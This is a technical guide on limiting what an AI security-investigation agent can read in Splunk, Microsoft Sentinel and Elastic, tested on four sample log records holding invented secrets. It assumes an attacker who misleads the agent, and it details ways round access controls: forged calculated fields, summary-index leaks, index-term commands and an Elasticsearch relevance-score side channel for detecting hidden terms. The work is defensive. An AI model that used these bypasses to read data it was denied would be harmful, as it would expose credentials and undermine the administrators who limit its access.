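Excluding the process logs stops an attacker who misleads the agent from using it to find the password of `svc_backup`. But R2 and R4 are still together in the sign-in logs, so the attacker can still match the mistyped password to Maria Keller. Excluding stores hides all three secrets only if it leaves the agent with nothing to read.

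R1 was also evidence. Suppose the alert concerns `svc_backup` connecting to FS-03. R1 shows that the employee dpatel started the connection from FS-02 at 08:52 with an ordinary Windows command. Without the process logs, the agent might see the backup account's sign-in but not the person or program behind it, and could mistake routine work for an intrusion. In the jsmith case, it could mistake an intrusion for a mistyped password.

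Sentinel's table search, Splunk's `index=*` and Elastic's `list_indices` tool cover only what the current user can access, so the agent may not detect that anything is missing. It can easily treat "no matching records" as evidence that nothing happened. Administrators can reduce this risk with almost no effort by listing in the agent's instructions the kinds of logs it can't see, so that it can report that it didn't check them.

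These results also depend on process starts having their own index or table, which is often not the case. Windows writes failed logons (event 4625) and process starts (event 4688) to the same security log, and a simple set-up sends the whole log to one Splunk index or one Sentinel table. The administrator could then hide R1 only by hiding Windows logons too.

Microsoft warns that the conditions on a Sentinel table don't protect data that Sentinel copies from it into incidents, bookmarks or the output of detection rules. If a rule fires on R1 and puts the command line into the alert, the password is in the one text that the agent is certain to read. Administrators should check which fields their detection rules copy before relying on table restrictions to keep secrets from the agent.

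### When to separate stores, and what it costs

Separate stores work well when sensitive records come from a few known systems and most investigations don't need them. Payroll and health system logs, for example, may contain salaries or diagnoses in nearly every record, but an agent investigating a suspicious sign-in rarely needs that information. When it does, a person with access can take over that part of the case.

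If a payroll team names its new data stream `logs-payroll-prod`, every Elastic key with the pattern `logs-*` can read it from the first day. Naming it `payroll-logs-prod` would avoid that, but listing exact names in the key protects better than relying on a naming rule that somebody will eventually forget.

If the sensitive logs already have their own index or table, the restriction takes a few lines of configuration. Otherwise, someone has to split an existing index or table. In Splunk, this means changing the settings that route incoming events, then finding every saved search and detection that refers to the old index. Existing events, including passwords, stay in the old index, so the agent may have to lose access to that index as well. Splunk also warns that data models, which organise events from several indexes for reporting, are difficult to secure because they are meant to share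 data across indexes.

Splitting data into separate indexes can have offsetting benefits. Splunk sets retention per index, so an organisation can delete payroll logs sooner than other data. Splunk also notes that large indexes full of dissimilar data can be slower to search.

In Sentinel, a second workspace takes more work to maintain than table-level permissions because it has its own settings and permissions. Microsoft recommends separate workspaces for cases such as a subsidiary with its own security team, and table-level permissions where someone needs only one type of event. An agent usually resembles the second case. Splitting access by team instead of by table can also require more machines. When several teams' devices send their logs through one forwarding server, Sentinel labels all the records with that server's identifier, so Azure can't separate the records by team unless each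 team has its own forwarding server.

Limiting the agent to particular stores doesn't help much with secrets scattered through essential logs. The password in R1 is dangerous for the agent to read, but thousands of other records in the same store are harmless and useful, and a store-level rule allows or blocks them all. A team could try to send only the dangerous records to a restricted store, but it would need software that recognises a password in a command line as the record arrives. That software could instead remove the password and leave the rest of R1 available to the agent.

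## Limiting the agent to particular records

A store-level rule has to treat R1 the same as the harmless records around it, but a record-level filter can, in principle, separate them. The filter is a condition that the platform adds to every query an identity runs, so that the query returns only records that meet it. The identity's record-level scope is all the records that meet the condition.

The condition applies whatever query the agent writes, unlike an instruction to the agent. Splunk, Sentinel and Elastic differ in what the condition can test and how easily someone can bypass it.

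### Splunk: search filters

A Splunk role can have a search filter, which the administrator writes in the `srchFilter` setting. This one limits the agent to records from the server FS-02:

```
[role_fs02_agent]
search = enabled
srchIndexesAllowed = process
srchFilter = host::FS-02
```

If the agent searches for `index=process program=net.exe`, Splunk in effect runs this instead:

```
index=process program=net.exe host::FS-02
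```

A filter can test the event's host, source, source type, index or other fields, with wildcards and the words AND, OR and NOT. According to Splunk, it can't contain saved searches, macros, subsearches, time operators or regular expressions. Without regular expressions, an administrator can't write a filter that recognizes passwords by their general pattern.

The double colon in `host::FS-02` tells Splunk to use an indexed field, which it wrote to disk when the event arrived. With an equals sign, Splunk may also use a field that it works out during the search, and users can define such fields themselves. *How do I restrict search terms (securely)?*, a post by mkolkebeck on Splunk's forum, describes an index that several teams shared, where one role had the filter `type=t1`. A user with that role could create a calculated field, which Splunk computes from a formula during the search, and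 have it set `type` to "t1" for every source. Every event in the index would then pass the filter.

Splunk calls saved definitions like this knowledge objects. Its role editor now warns that filters with an equals sign are not secure because users' knowledge objects can bypass them. But Splunk's reference page for role settings lists `host=` and `sourcetype=` among the accepted terms, so an administrator who copies from it will write the less secure form. mkolkebeck recommends using only indexed fields or exact strings from the raw event.

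An agent whose only tool runs searches probably can't create a calculated field. But the agent often uses an analyst's account, and someone who steals that account's credentials may be able to create one. The attacker wouldn't have to guess which field to fake, because users can see the filter in a search job's properties, according to mkolkebeck. Users can also share calculated fields, so a colleague's field could weaken the filter by accident.

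Splunk can't apply search filters to accelerated data models, which are summaries it builds in advance to make reports faster. Its standard data model for endpoint activity includes the full command line, so a summary of the process logs could contain the password in R1. Search filters also don't cover lookup files, which are reference tables such as lists of staff or machines. In reubentrapdoor's *srchFilter and inputlookup*, a user with the filter `role=linux` got all four rows of a lookup file of machines, including the two for Windows machines.

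In its advice on securing indexes, Splunk says that search filters "are not security controls" and recommends restricting indexes instead. A filter is still useful once the agent is limited to a short list of indexes, because it keeps the agent from accidentally reading another team's records. But an organisation shouldn't rely on it to stop an attacker from getting a password.

### Sentinel: conditions that Azure checks during a query

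Sentinel has two ways to filter records. Azure's granular RBAC checks a condition when a query runs. Sentinel scoping tags records when they arrive and limits users to records with certain tags.

Granular RBAC is the same feature that can limit an agent to certain tables. Frenkel (2025), in *Public Preview*, suggested using it to divide data by organisational unit, region or sensitivity. It became generally available on 19 November 2025, according to Frenkel's *General Availability* (2025). To filter rows as well as tables, the administrator adds a second expression to the condition, straight after the one that names `SigninLogs`:

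```
AND
@Resource[Microsoft.OperationalInsights/workspaces/tables/record:UserPrincipalName<$key_case_sensitive$>]
  StringLikeIgnoreCase 'example.com'
```

With both expressions in place, the agent can read a row only if it is in `SigninLogs` and its user name contains `example.com`.

The operators can test whether a column equals a value, starts with it or contains it as a whole term. Each test has a negative form and a form that ignores case, and some can compare the column with a list of values. The operators work only on text, so Microsoft suggests converting other types of data to text with a transformation, a rule that changes records on arrival. A transformation can also replace a network address with the name of its subnet, which is easier to test.

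Whole-term matching is a poor way to find secrets. A condition that excludes the term "password" would hide a command containing `--password`, but not one containing `--dbpassword`. The underscore in `access_token` may also be a problem, because Microsoft lists only letters, digits, `@`, `.` and `-` as permitted characters. That list is probably incomplete, though, since one of Microsoft's samples tests for "Check Point", which contains a space.

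Microsoft describes two strategies for writing conditions. The first allows access only to what the condition specifies. In Microsoft's example, a network team can read only firewall records from two manufacturers. The second allows access to everything except what the condition specifies. Microsoft's example hides the chief executive's records in two tables from junior analysts.

Mistakes are more dangerous in a condition that excludes records than in one that lists permitted values. Microsoft's walkthrough tells the administrator to exclude a computer called `CEOlaptop`, but the finished code excludes `CEOlaptop1`. This leaves the real laptop's records visible without producing an error. The same mistake in a list of permitted values would hide records that the user needs, and the user would probably complain. The example also uses a case-sensitive test for `CEO@contoso.com`, so a record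 with the address in lowercase would remain visible. The chief executive's records in every other table would also remain visible.

Azure conditions are harder to bypass than Splunk's filters in one respect, because a condition on a table also applies to any function (a saved KQL query) that reads the table.

Like table conditions, row conditions don't protect the copies that Sentinel writes to other tables for bookmarks, incidents and the output of detection rules. They also don't protect tables exported to other storage, where access depends on that storage's permissions. A condition that lists every permitted table reduces the risk, because the agent can't query the tables that hold copies unless the administrator includes them. A condition that allows everything except R1's original table would let the agent query all the tables that hold copies.

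### Sentinel: tags that Microsoft adds on arrival

tomasbeerthuis (2026), in *Microsoft Sentinel is now supported in Unified RBAC with row-level access*, announced Sentinel scoping in March 2026 as a public preview that would start in April. An administrator sets it up in three steps:

1. Create a scope, such as "Spain", in Microsoft's Defender portal.
2. Assign the scope to a role, and the role to a user or group.
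3. Write a rule for each table that selects the rows to tag, such as `Location == 'Spain'`.

From then on, Sentinel tags matching records as they arrive. A user whose sole scope is "Spain" sees only records tagged "Spain". Scoped users can't see records that match no rule, which is a safer default than an exclusion that somebody has to keep up to date.

Sentinel can't tag records it already holds, so a scoped agent has almost nothing to read on the first day and only a month's records after a month. An organisation can have at most 100 scopes, which is enough for regions or business units but not enough to give every employee or investigation its own.

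Microsoft also excludes the tables of Defender XDR, its suite for detecting attacks on computers, email and accounts. Those tables include records of the programs that ran on each computer, with their command lines. If Defender had collected R1, an administrator couldn't use a scope to separate it from the other process records. Defender can separately limit users to groups of devices, but tomasbeerthuis warns that those limits don't apply once an organisation copies Defender data into Sentinel.

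Scoping restricts alerts more cautiously than Azure's conditions do. Scoped users can see an alert only if the detection rule includes the scope column, `SentinelScope_CF`, in its output. An administrator who forgets the column hides the alert from the agent, but doesn't expose another region's data.

| | Azure's granular RBAC | Sentinel scoping |
|---|---|---|
| When the platform applies the rule | when a query runs | when a record arrives |
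| What the rule can test | table names and text columns | most things a KQL expression can test |
| Records from before the rule | covered | never tagged, so hidden from scoped users |
| Alerts made from filtered records | not protected by the condition | hidden unless the detection rule passes on the scope |
| Main limits | text comparisons only | 100 scopes; no Defender XDR tables |

The agent's account may be a bigger problem than any of these limits. Under Microsoft's 2025 instructions for connecting to Sentinel's MCP server, the account needs at least the Security Reader role, one of the broad Entra ID roles that can read the whole data lake. Microsoft warns that scopes don't restrict a user who also has such a role. An administrator who follows both these instructions and the ones for setting up scopes could therefore end up with an agent that can read everything despite its scope.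 The administrator can check by signing in with the agent's account and searching for a record outside the scope.

Administrators who use Azure conditions also have a reason to test them again this winter, because a condition that worked in the summer may not limit the same queries after Microsoft's switch to Unified RBAC, Defender's newer permission system. Scoping depends on Unified RBAC, and Microsoft's customer notice *MC1457836* schedules the automatic switch between late September and late December 2026. Once Unified RBAC is active for a Sentinel workspace, it replaces Azure's permissions as the main source of access to Sentinel, according to tomasbeerthuis.

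### Elastic: a query inside the role

Elastic's version is document-level security. The administrator writes a query into the role, and Elasticsearch returns only documents that match it:

```
"names": ["logs-process-*"],
"privileges": ["read"],
"query": {
  "term": { "host": "FS-02" }
}
```

The role query can use most of Elasticsearch's query language, so it can be more precise than a Splunk filter or an Azure condition. It can also contain a template that fills in details of the current user. Elastic's *Controlling access at the document and field level* gives an example in which users see only documents with their group's number. Because Elastic's agent tools run as the current user, a single such role could limit each analyst's agent to records from that analyst's region.

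If the administrator leaves out the `query` line, the role grants access to every document in the index. The agent also gets this access if it has a second role for the index without a query. Elastic recommends considering separate indexes when an organisation needs to restrict both documents and fields.

Elastic's filtered aliases look similar, but Elastic warns that they are not a secure way to restrict access to documents. A filtered alias is an alternative name for an index, with a filter attached by an administrator.

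### What an agent can learn by counting hidden records

Elasticsearch never returns a document that fails the role query. According to Elastic's *Security limitations*, however, a restricted user can still count how many of these hidden documents contain a given term (a unit of text in the search index, often a single word).

One way to do this uses relevance scores. When Elasticsearch ranks search results, it gives a rare word more weight than a common one. To work out how rare a word is, it counts the documents in the index that contain it, including those the user can't read. A simple version of the formula is:

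```
weight = 1 + ln(N / (n + 1))
```

Here N is the number of documents in the index and n is the number that contain the word. Suppose the index has a million documents, and the agent can read one that contains a certain word. If no other document contains the word, its weight is 14.12. If one hidden document also contains it, the weight is 13.72. The agent can't open the hidden document, but it can tell from the lower score that the document exists.

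In *Side-Channel Attacks on Shared Search Indexes* (2017), Wang, Grubbs and colleagues used this effect against GitHub, a code-hosting site whose search ran on Elasticsearch. They wrote a document containing a guess and a long random string, then searched for each. If the guess scored lower than the string, someone else's document in the same part of the index also contained the guess. They tested 50 terms they had planted in a private document and 50 they had not. Over 50 repetitions, the method made no mistakes.

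The terms in that test were long and random, which avoided accidental matches. But almost every four- or five-character guess turned up somewhere on GitHub, and false matches disappeared only at 11 characters. GitHub also used a different filter from Elastic's document-level security, but Elastic confirms that scores under document-level security ignore the role query too.

The method needs a document that contains the guess and that the agent can read. An agent with read-only access can't create one, but outsiders write part of a SIEM's logs. An attacker could type the guess into the user-name box of a sign-in page and wait for the failed attempt to reach the index. If the agent can read that record, the attacker can use the record to compare scores.

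GitHub allowed 5,000 searches an hour, from which Wang and colleagues estimated about 120,000 guesses a day per account. At that rate, trying every possibility would take:

| What the attacker wants to know | Possibilities | Time |
|---|---|---|
| whether hidden records contain one particular name | 1 | one search |
| which of a million common passwords they contain | 1 million | about 8 days |
| which nine-digit identity numbers they contain | 1 billion | about 23 years |
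| a random 128-bit token | about 3 × 10³⁸ | not feasible |

An organisation's own Elasticsearch may accept far more searches than GitHub did, so an attacker with a stolen API key and a script could be faster. A misled agent would probably be much slower, and anyone who checked its query history would easily notice thousands of odd searches.

The password in R1 is weaker than it looks because Elasticsearch's standard text analysis splits `Copper-Lantern-58` at the hyphens into three terms, which an attacker can test separately. Testing a list of 20,000 English words would take about four hours. Command lines contain many ordinary words, so the matches alone would not reveal the password. But if 200 of the words turned up in hidden records, the attacker would have 4 million combinations of two words and a two-digit number left to try, instead of 40 billion. Wang and colleagues point out the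 same weakness in API keys that contain hyphens. If the administrator had configured the field to store each command line as one exact value, the attacker would have to guess the whole command.

The password in R2 is safer if Elasticsearch stores user names as exact values, because the attacker can then test only complete terms. If the attacker could test part of a term, they could find the password's 14 characters one at a time in at most about 1,330 guesses, since a keyboard can type about 95 characters. For users with document-level security, Elastic also disables a function that completes partial terms.

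Elastic's warning may cover more than counting, though. Elastic says users could "learn about field names and terms" that exist only in hidden documents, but doesn't explain how. If a request can reveal terms that nobody has guessed, it could leak R2 in a single step.

Counting is most useful to an attacker who already has a specific question. One search could show whether hidden personnel records mention Maria Keller. Another could show whether the security team's hidden records mention the attacker's server. An attacker who finds the server mentioned could then leave or change methods. Neither search involves a password or takes much time.

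When Wang and colleagues reported the attack, Elastic suggested giving each customer a separate index, turning off scoring, or keeping sensitive terms in fields that don't affect ranking. Separate indexes are the most practical option for a SIEM. Scoring is hard to turn off for an agent that can call Elasticsearch directly, and an administrator would have to identify the sensitive terms before moving them to other fields.

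### Testing record filters on the four records

Suppose an administrator knows that the logs contain passwords and decides to exclude every record with the word "password". Splunk's *Limit search terms using search filters* has a sample that hides all records mentioning one employee, and the administrator could adapt it:

```
srchFilter = NOT TERM(password)
```

This hides none of the four records. The command in R1 contains a password but not the word "password", because `net use` accepts the password without a label. R2 has a password in place of a user name, and the secret in R3 is labelled `access_token`.

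The filter hides useful evidence. Windows describes many failed logons as "Unknown user name or bad password". If Splunk stores that message with the event, the filter hides failed logons like the one in the jsmith case, but the agent can still read the password in R1.

Other filters do better, but each one catches only the secret it was written for:

| Filter | Records the agent can read | Secrets exposed |
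|---|---|---|
| exclude the word "password" | R1, R2, R3, R4 | 3 |
| exclude the user name `mkeller@example.com` | R1, R2, R3 | 3 |
| exclude records containing `access_token` | R1, R2, R4 | 2 |
| in the sign-in logs, allow only user names containing `example.com` | R1, R3, R4 | 2 |
| allow only records from the host FS-02 | R1 | 1 |
| allow only records with a UK location | R2, R4 | 1 |
| allow only records with a Spanish location | none | 0 |

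The second filter copies Microsoft's example of protecting the chief executive. When applied to Maria Keller, it hides her ordinary sign-in but leaves her password readable, because the record with the password doesn't contain her name. The filter does make it harder to tell whose password it is, though.

The fourth filter is the most promising way to protect R2, because the administrator only has to know what a valid user name looks like, not how to recognise a password. R2 fails that test, but every other attempt with an unfamiliar name fails it too. Those include an attacker's guesses at account names, which an agent investigating failed sign-ins would need to see. The filter also doesn't help with R1, because a command line has no standard form to check against.

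Record filters separate regions, teams and devices well because those are usually fields with a small set of known values. The administrator can list the permitted values and check the result. An agent that handles only Spanish sign-ins can't read any of the four records, so an attacker who misleads it can't use it to find the secrets in them. The filter protects those secrets even though nobody knew which records contained them, but the agent can still read any secrets in the Spanish records.

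Dividing records by region also makes some investigations harder. If someone signs in as Maria Keller from Leeds and again from Madrid ten minutes later, the two records together suggest a stolen password, but the Spanish agent sees only the second, which looks ordinary. Such cases need a person or another agent with access to both regions.

R1 and R3 have no location field, so a filter by region hides them from everyone the filter applies to, including the UK team. The administrator would have to add a region to server and application logs as they arrive, perhaps by looking up the host name in a list.

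Even a filter that recognised every password would hide too much. To keep the password of `svc_backup` from the agent, it would have to remove all of R1, including the user, host and program that explain why the account connected to FS-03.

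## Hiding particular fields

To keep R1 readable without the password of `svc_backup`, an administrator has to restrict what the agent sees inside the record. An identity's field-level scope is the set of fields it can read in the records open to it, and how much of each value it gets. A platform can narrow that scope by removing a field, by replacing its whole value, or by masking part of the value and leaving the rest. Applied to the message in R3, the three operations give:

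```
original   message="request failed: GET /v1/orders?access_token=INVENTED-9d27e6 status=502"
removed    (no message field)
replaced   message="HIDDEN"
masked     message="request failed: GET /v1/orders?access_token=XXXX status=502"
```

Masking leaves an investigator the most information, but it is the hardest to get right because software has to find the secret inside the text. Splunk supports all three methods, Elastic's field permissions can only remove fields, and Sentinel supports none of the three.

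### Elastic: lists of permitted fields

Elastic calls its version field-level security. The administrator adds a list of fields to the part of a role that names the indices:

```
"names": ["logs-process-*"],
"privileges": ["read"],
"field_security": {
  "grant": ["time", "host", "user", "program"]
}
```

An agent with this role can read four fields of R1 and can't read the command line. The administrator could also grant everything and list the exception:

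```
"field_security": {
  "grant": ["*"],
  "except": ["command_line"]
}
```

Both roles hide the command line today, but the role with `*` also exposes any field that a software update adds later, just as a wildcard exposes new indexes.

A few metadata fields, such as the document's identifier and the name of its index, always stay visible. If the administrator leaves `field_security` out of a role, the role grants access to every field. An empty `grant` list leaves only the metadata visible, whereas an empty permission list on an Elastic API key adds no restrictions.

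Elasticsearch normally keeps the original document in `_source`, so a field permission must cover `_source` to be useful. *Field & document level security*, a personal study note, says Elasticsearch removes hidden fields from `_source` and makes them unsearchable. Elastic also stops restricted users from cloning, shrinking or splitting an index, because they could then read its contents under another name.

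There is less public evidence on ES|QL. Elastic's list of security limitations has no exception for it. In *ESQL*, an issue on Elastic's code repository, alex-spies wrote that `LOOKUP JOIN`, which adds fields from another index, seemed to respect field permissions, and asked for tests to confirm it. A plain `FROM` query in the same issue returned only the two permitted columns, but this proves little because the test index defined no others.

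ES|QL probably does respect the restriction, but an administrator can check in a minute by running this query with the agent's account:

```
FROM logs-process-* METADATA _source
| KEEP _source
| LIMIT 5
```

If a command line appears in the output, the restriction has failed.

### The second copy in the raw message

The first sample role in Elastic's guide to field permissions grants three fields: `category`, `@timestamp` and `message`. In Elastic's naming convention, `message` holds the readable text of the event, which for a Windows process start normally includes the full command line. A role that hides `process.command_line` but grants `message` can therefore still expose a password in the command line.

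Other fields may also contain the command. In Elastic's convention, `process.args` holds the command split into separate words, and some set-ups use `event.original` to keep the log line exactly as it arrived. When one program starts another, Sysmon includes the first program's command line in the second program's record, so a password can appear in both records.

An agent could find one of these copies without an attacker's help. If it queries `process.command_line` and gets an error that the column doesn't exist, it could reasonably try a different field next. Microsoft's demonstration agent recovered from a failed query in much the same way.

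To check whether a hidden command also appears in other fields, an administrator can run a harmless program with a distinctive made-up word in its command, wait for the record to arrive, and search every field for that word using the agent's account. This is more reliable than reading a list of field names, because the names don't show which fields contain the same text.

### Splunk: filters that hide a field from everyone

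A Splunk field filter hides a field from every role except those that an administrator exempts and any roles that inherit from them, whereas an Elastic role lists what its holders may read. The Splunk filter changes search results but not the stored events.

An administrator can set a Splunk field filter to delete a field, replace its value with a string such as `XXXX`, or replace it with a hash, a fixed-length code calculated from the value, according to Splunk's *Protect PII, PHI, and other sensitive data with field filters*. The same value always gives the same hash, so an agent can count accounts or follow one machine through the logs without seeing their names. However, anyone who can guess a value can check the guess by hashing it and comparing the two hashes.

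For an agent, replacing a field's value with a string such as `HIDDEN` is usually better than deleting the field. Windows doesn't record command lines by default, so an agent that finds no command line could reasonably conclude that none was recorded. The string shows that a value exists and that a person with more access could read it.

The raw-message problem is worse in Splunk, because Splunk extracts most fields from the raw text, itself a field called `_raw`, when a search runs. Splunk's *Fields and field values* therefore distinguishes two types of filter. An indexed field filter covers a field that Splunk wrote to disk when the event arrived, such as `host` or `source`. A `_raw` filter uses a regular expression, a pattern that describes text, to find and change part of the raw text. Most sensitive fields need a `_raw` filter, and an indexed field needs both types if its value also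 appears in the raw text.

Regular expressions make masking possible. This pattern matches the token in R3:

```
access_token=[^ &]+
```

A filter can replace `access_token=` and everything after it, up to the next space or ampersand, with `access_token=XXXX`. This hides the token but leaves the service, page and error readable.

R1 is harder because the password has no label. A pattern could mask the word that comes after `net use` and a shared folder. This would work on R1, but it would miss passwords given to other programs in a different format, and passwords inside encoded PowerShell commands, where the text to match isn't readable. A team can write patterns for the programs it knows its staff use, but it will learn about the others only when somebody finds a password in the logs.

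### Commands that bypass the event

Splunk has told customers who run Enterprise Security, its SIEM product, not to use field filters in production until they have planned for "restricted commands". These commands read index files or stored summaries instead of retrieving events, so a filter that edits events doesn't change their results. Splunk therefore disabled them for everyone on any index with a filter. The original five were `tstats`, `typeahead`, `walklex`, `mstats` and `mpreview`.

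Losing `tstats` was the serious problem. This command quickly searches accelerated data models, which are summaries that Splunk builds in advance. Splunk's *Managing data models in Enterprise Security* explains that most of Enterprise Security's detections and dashboards rely on these models. A team that hid one field to protect employees' privacy could therefore have stopped many of its detections.

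Splunk has since lifted most of the restrictions. It lifted them for `typeahead` and `walklex` first, and Splunk (2026) announced in the notes for Enterprise 10.2, released on 15 January, that `tstats` would work on filtered indexes. Only `mstats` and `mpreview`, which search numerical measurements, remain restricted. Splunk (2026) also declared field filters, previously a preview feature, generally available and on by default in the newest version, Enterprise 10.6, on 30 September. Administrators can now create filters without enabling the feature first, but Splunk hides nothing until somebody creates one.

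Version 10.6 still includes the warning to Enterprise Security customers, and it is worth heeding even though `tstats` now works. Splunk applies field filters before every other step of a search, including in the searches that build data model summaries. If a filter removes the command line from process records, a detection that looks for encoded PowerShell commands in the summary would keep running but never find any. In its *READ THIS* warning on downstream effects, Splunk says that later operations might break if they depend on values that a filter has changed.

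The administrator can avoid this by exempting the role that builds the summaries. But the summaries then contain the hidden values, and Splunk warns that anyone with access to a summary may see more sensitive data. Neither choice is good for command lines, though the choice doesn't matter for a field that no detection uses.

The support for `tstats` also has a gap that affects R1. Splunk's *Support for tstats in searches on indexes with field filters* explains that `tstats` reads the terms in the index files and ignores `_raw` filters. Splunk does apply indexed field filters to `tstats` searches, and it covers labelled values in the raw event if the label is followed by an equals sign or a double colon, but not a single colon, a comma or a dollar sign.

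A second filter, for a field named `access_token`, should therefore cover the token in R3. The password in R1, `Copper-Lantern-58`, has no label, so a filter can't target it by name. Even if a `_raw` filter masks the password in the event, it remains a term in the index files. An agent that could run `walklex`, which lists those terms, could probably retrieve it.

Splunk's protection of labelled fields is broad enough to be inconvenient. If a filter protects `password`, Splunk blocks `tstats` searches for terms that begin with `passwo`. It also blocks searches for terms that begin with `passwordnew`, because a user could treat the letters "new" as the separator between a label and its value.

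There are three other ways around a filter:

- A role with the capability `run_commands_ignoring_field_filter` can use the restricted commands on every filtered index. Splunk's *READ THIS* warning on restricted commands suggests it for highly trusted users, which an agent reading attackers' text is not.
- Filters apply only to searches that begin with `search`, `tstats`, `typeahead` or `walklex`. Splunk's *Support for generating commands* gives `inputcsv`, which reads a saved file of results, as an example of a command they don't cover.
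- Filters don't protect remote data in a federated search, in which one Splunk installation searches another. An agent at a company with a separate Splunk for each subsidiary could read the field there unless it is restricted by other means.

### A host name that appeared in the summary index

Splunk applies a field filter only while a search is running. The filter doesn't protect saved results, so anyone who can open those results sees everything the search returned. Scheduled searches normally run with the permissions of their owner, who is often an administrator.

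Splunk's *Limitations on using field filters in your environment* shows how this can go wrong in a summary index, which stores the results of a scheduled search so that later searches can use them. In the example, a filter replaces the `host` field with a SHA-256 hash, and the admin role is exempt from the filter. An administrator sets up the scheduled search. A user with a restricted role called `test` then searches the summary index and sees this (shortened here):

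```
search_name=TestSummary  orig_host="test-mbp-571a7"  action=upload_mmdb_files
host=c1fe560f903b48c9...
```

The filter hides the name in `host`, but the same name is readable in `orig_host`. The scheduled search ran under a role exempt from the filter, so it returned the true name, and Splunk saved it under a new field name that the filter doesn't cover.

Because the name and its hash appear side by side in this record, the user learns which machine the hash stands for and can recognise it in every other record where the filter uses the same kind of hash.

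When the restricted `test` role sets up the scheduled search instead, both fields contain the hash. Splunk recommends using a restricted role this way for summary indexes. For reports, it recommends two versions, one from a filtered search for general use and one from an exempt search for people allowed to see everything. An organisation that adds field filters to protect data from an agent should also check its existing summary indexes and saved reports, since a new filter won't remove values that earlier searches saved there under other names.

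### Sentinel: conditions on columns that don't hide columns

An Azure condition can name a column but can't hide it, because Azure uses the column's value only to decide whether to return the row. If a condition tests `UserPrincipalName`, Azure returns every matching row with all its columns, including the user name.

Microsoft documents no permission that hides a column in either Log Analytics or the data lake. It describes granular RBAC as controlling access at the table or row level. Sentinel scoping is row-level, and Microsoft describes access control within the data lake's tables as row-level too.

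In a forum post, *Log Analytics workspace with RBAC to limit access to certain table(s)*, a Sentinel user asked how to give a support team access to only three of the five columns in a table. The user suspected that this was impossible and was considering exporting the logs to a separate SQL database.

Saving a KQL query as a function that drops a column from the results with the `project-away` operator doesn't hide the column from an agent. To run the function, the agent needs permission to read the underlying table, and with that permission it can query the table directly.

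Microsoft hasn't added column control to Sentinel's permissions, though the query language, KQL, doesn't prevent it. Azure Data Explorer, a related Microsoft database that also uses KQL, has been able to mask values for some users since at least 2020. Microsoft's *Row Level Security now generally available for Azure Data Explorer* (2020) gives an example that checks whether the user belongs to a particular group before showing full credit card numbers.

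The nearest substitute in Sentinel is a second table. A summary rule runs a query on a schedule and writes the results to a new table. The administrator can leave the command line out of the query and give the agent access to the new table only. This works, because the agent has no permission for the original, but it has several costs:

- The rule processes records in batches, so the agent sees them late.
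- Microsoft's *Aggregate data in a Log Analytics workspace by using summary rules* says that the rules are most worthwhile when the results are 0.01% of the source's volume or less. A copy of every record with one column missing is nearly as big as the source.
- If the administrator later removes another field from the rule's query, its column stays in the new table until somebody deletes it by hand. The agent could presumably still read the old values.

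### Testing field controls on the four records

The table below assumes that the agent can read all three stores and that, except in the second row, no other field repeats the hidden value:

| What the administrator hides | What the agent loses | Secrets exposed |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | Maria Keller's name, though her email address still identifies her | 3 |
| `command_line`, with a raw copy left readable | almost nothing | 3 |
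| `command_line` | the shared folder and account in R1 | 2 |
| `message` | the page and error in R3 | 2 |
| only the token in `message` | nothing it needs | 2 |
| `user_name` | the account in every sign-in record | 2 |
| `command_line`, `message` and `user_name` | all of the above except the name | 0 |

Elastic can produce every row except the one that hides only the token. Splunk can produce every row, subject to the gap in `tstats`. Sentinel would need a copied table for each row.

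How much the agent loses when the command line is hidden depends on the alert. If `svc_backup` connects to FS-03 unexpectedly, R1 without its command line shows only that dpatel ran `net.exe` on FS-02 at 08:52. It doesn't show `svc_backup` or FS-03, so the agent would have to guess from the time that the two events are related. The agent would lose less in the jsmith case. If the record names the parent program in its own field, the agent could still see that Word started PowerShell, which is suspicious whatever the command was.

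R2 is the more difficult record because few people would think to hide the user name in a sign-in log, and an agent needs it to tell whose sign-in failed. Hashing user names would be a compromise, since the agent could still count failures for each account. But an alert usually starts with a name, so somebody would have to give the agent the matching hash and translate its findings afterwards. The team would have to do this for every investigation to protect a few passwords typed into the user name field by mistake.

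The last row does better than any store or record restriction in the earlier tests, which exposed no secrets only when they left the agent nothing to read. Here the agent can still read the times, machines, programs, addresses and results. That may be enough for a first pass, such as noticing 50 failed sign-ins from one address, but it doesn't show which accounts the attacker tried. Hiding these three fields also doesn't protect secrets in other fields, such as tokens that the next application might write to a field called `details`.

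### Fields with predictable contents

Field controls work well when a sensitive value has its own field and investigators rarely need it. For example, the administrator knows which field holds national identity numbers, every value in that field is sensitive, and an agent can investigate a suspicious sign-in without them. Salaries, home addresses and dates of birth are similar. In Elastic, the administrator leaves such fields out of the `grant` list. In Splunk, a filter can delete the value, or replace it if the agent needs to know that there was one.

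Even these fields need testing. Splunk's documentation uses `ssn`, a US social security number, as an example of a protected field. If an application writes `ssn: 123-45-6789` with a colon, the filter won't protect the number in a `tstats` search. The number may also appear in free text, perhaps in an error message that quotes a submitted form.

Field controls fail on free text, because a command line or an error message can contain almost anything. The administrator must either hide the whole field, including the evidence in it, or write patterns for secrets whose form is already known. In *Mask credit card numbers but keep originals for investigation*, salohiddin asked Splunk's forum how to hide card numbers from most users while keeping them available for investigations. PickleRick, who answered, knew of only one completely sure method, which was to store a masked copy of each event for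 general use and the original in a separate, restricted index. PickleRick also objected that field filters were still a preview, which is no longer true in 10.6. Storing two copies still suits an agent, because one that can read only the masked copy can't recover the number with a different command or from another field.

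## Limiting time range, commands and tools

Administrators can also limit how far back a query can search, which commands it can use, how many rows it can return, and whether the agent can write queries at all. Some of these limits reduce what the agent can read, while others only slow it down, and a setting's name doesn't always make clear which it does.

### How far back a query can look

A Splunk role has two time settings, both in seconds. Here the first is seven days and the second is one day:

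```
[role_signin_agent]
srchTimeEarliest = 604800
srchTimeWin = 86400
```

`srchTimeEarliest` limits the age of the data, so the agent can't retrieve an event more than seven days old. `srchTimeWin` limits the time range a single search can cover, which Splunk counts back from the latest time in the query. The agent chooses that latest time, so with `srchTimeWin` alone it can search yesterday, then the day before, and so on back to the oldest event in Splunk.

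| Limits in the role | Oldest event the agent can read, if Splunk keeps a year | Searches needed to read everything |
|---|---|---|
| one-day `srchTimeWin` only | one year | 365 |
| seven-day `srchTimeEarliest` only | seven days | 1 |
| both | seven days | 7 |

Only `srchTimeEarliest` narrows the read scope. `srchTimeWin` mostly protects the servers from slow searches.

Both settings default to -1, which means no limit. Splunk also accepts 0, which is more dangerous because it removes the limit even when another of the user's roles sets one, whereas -1 lets that role's limit apply. Neither setting applies to real-time searches, which return events as they arrive. Splunk controls those with a separate capability, `rtsearch`, which most investigation agents don't need.

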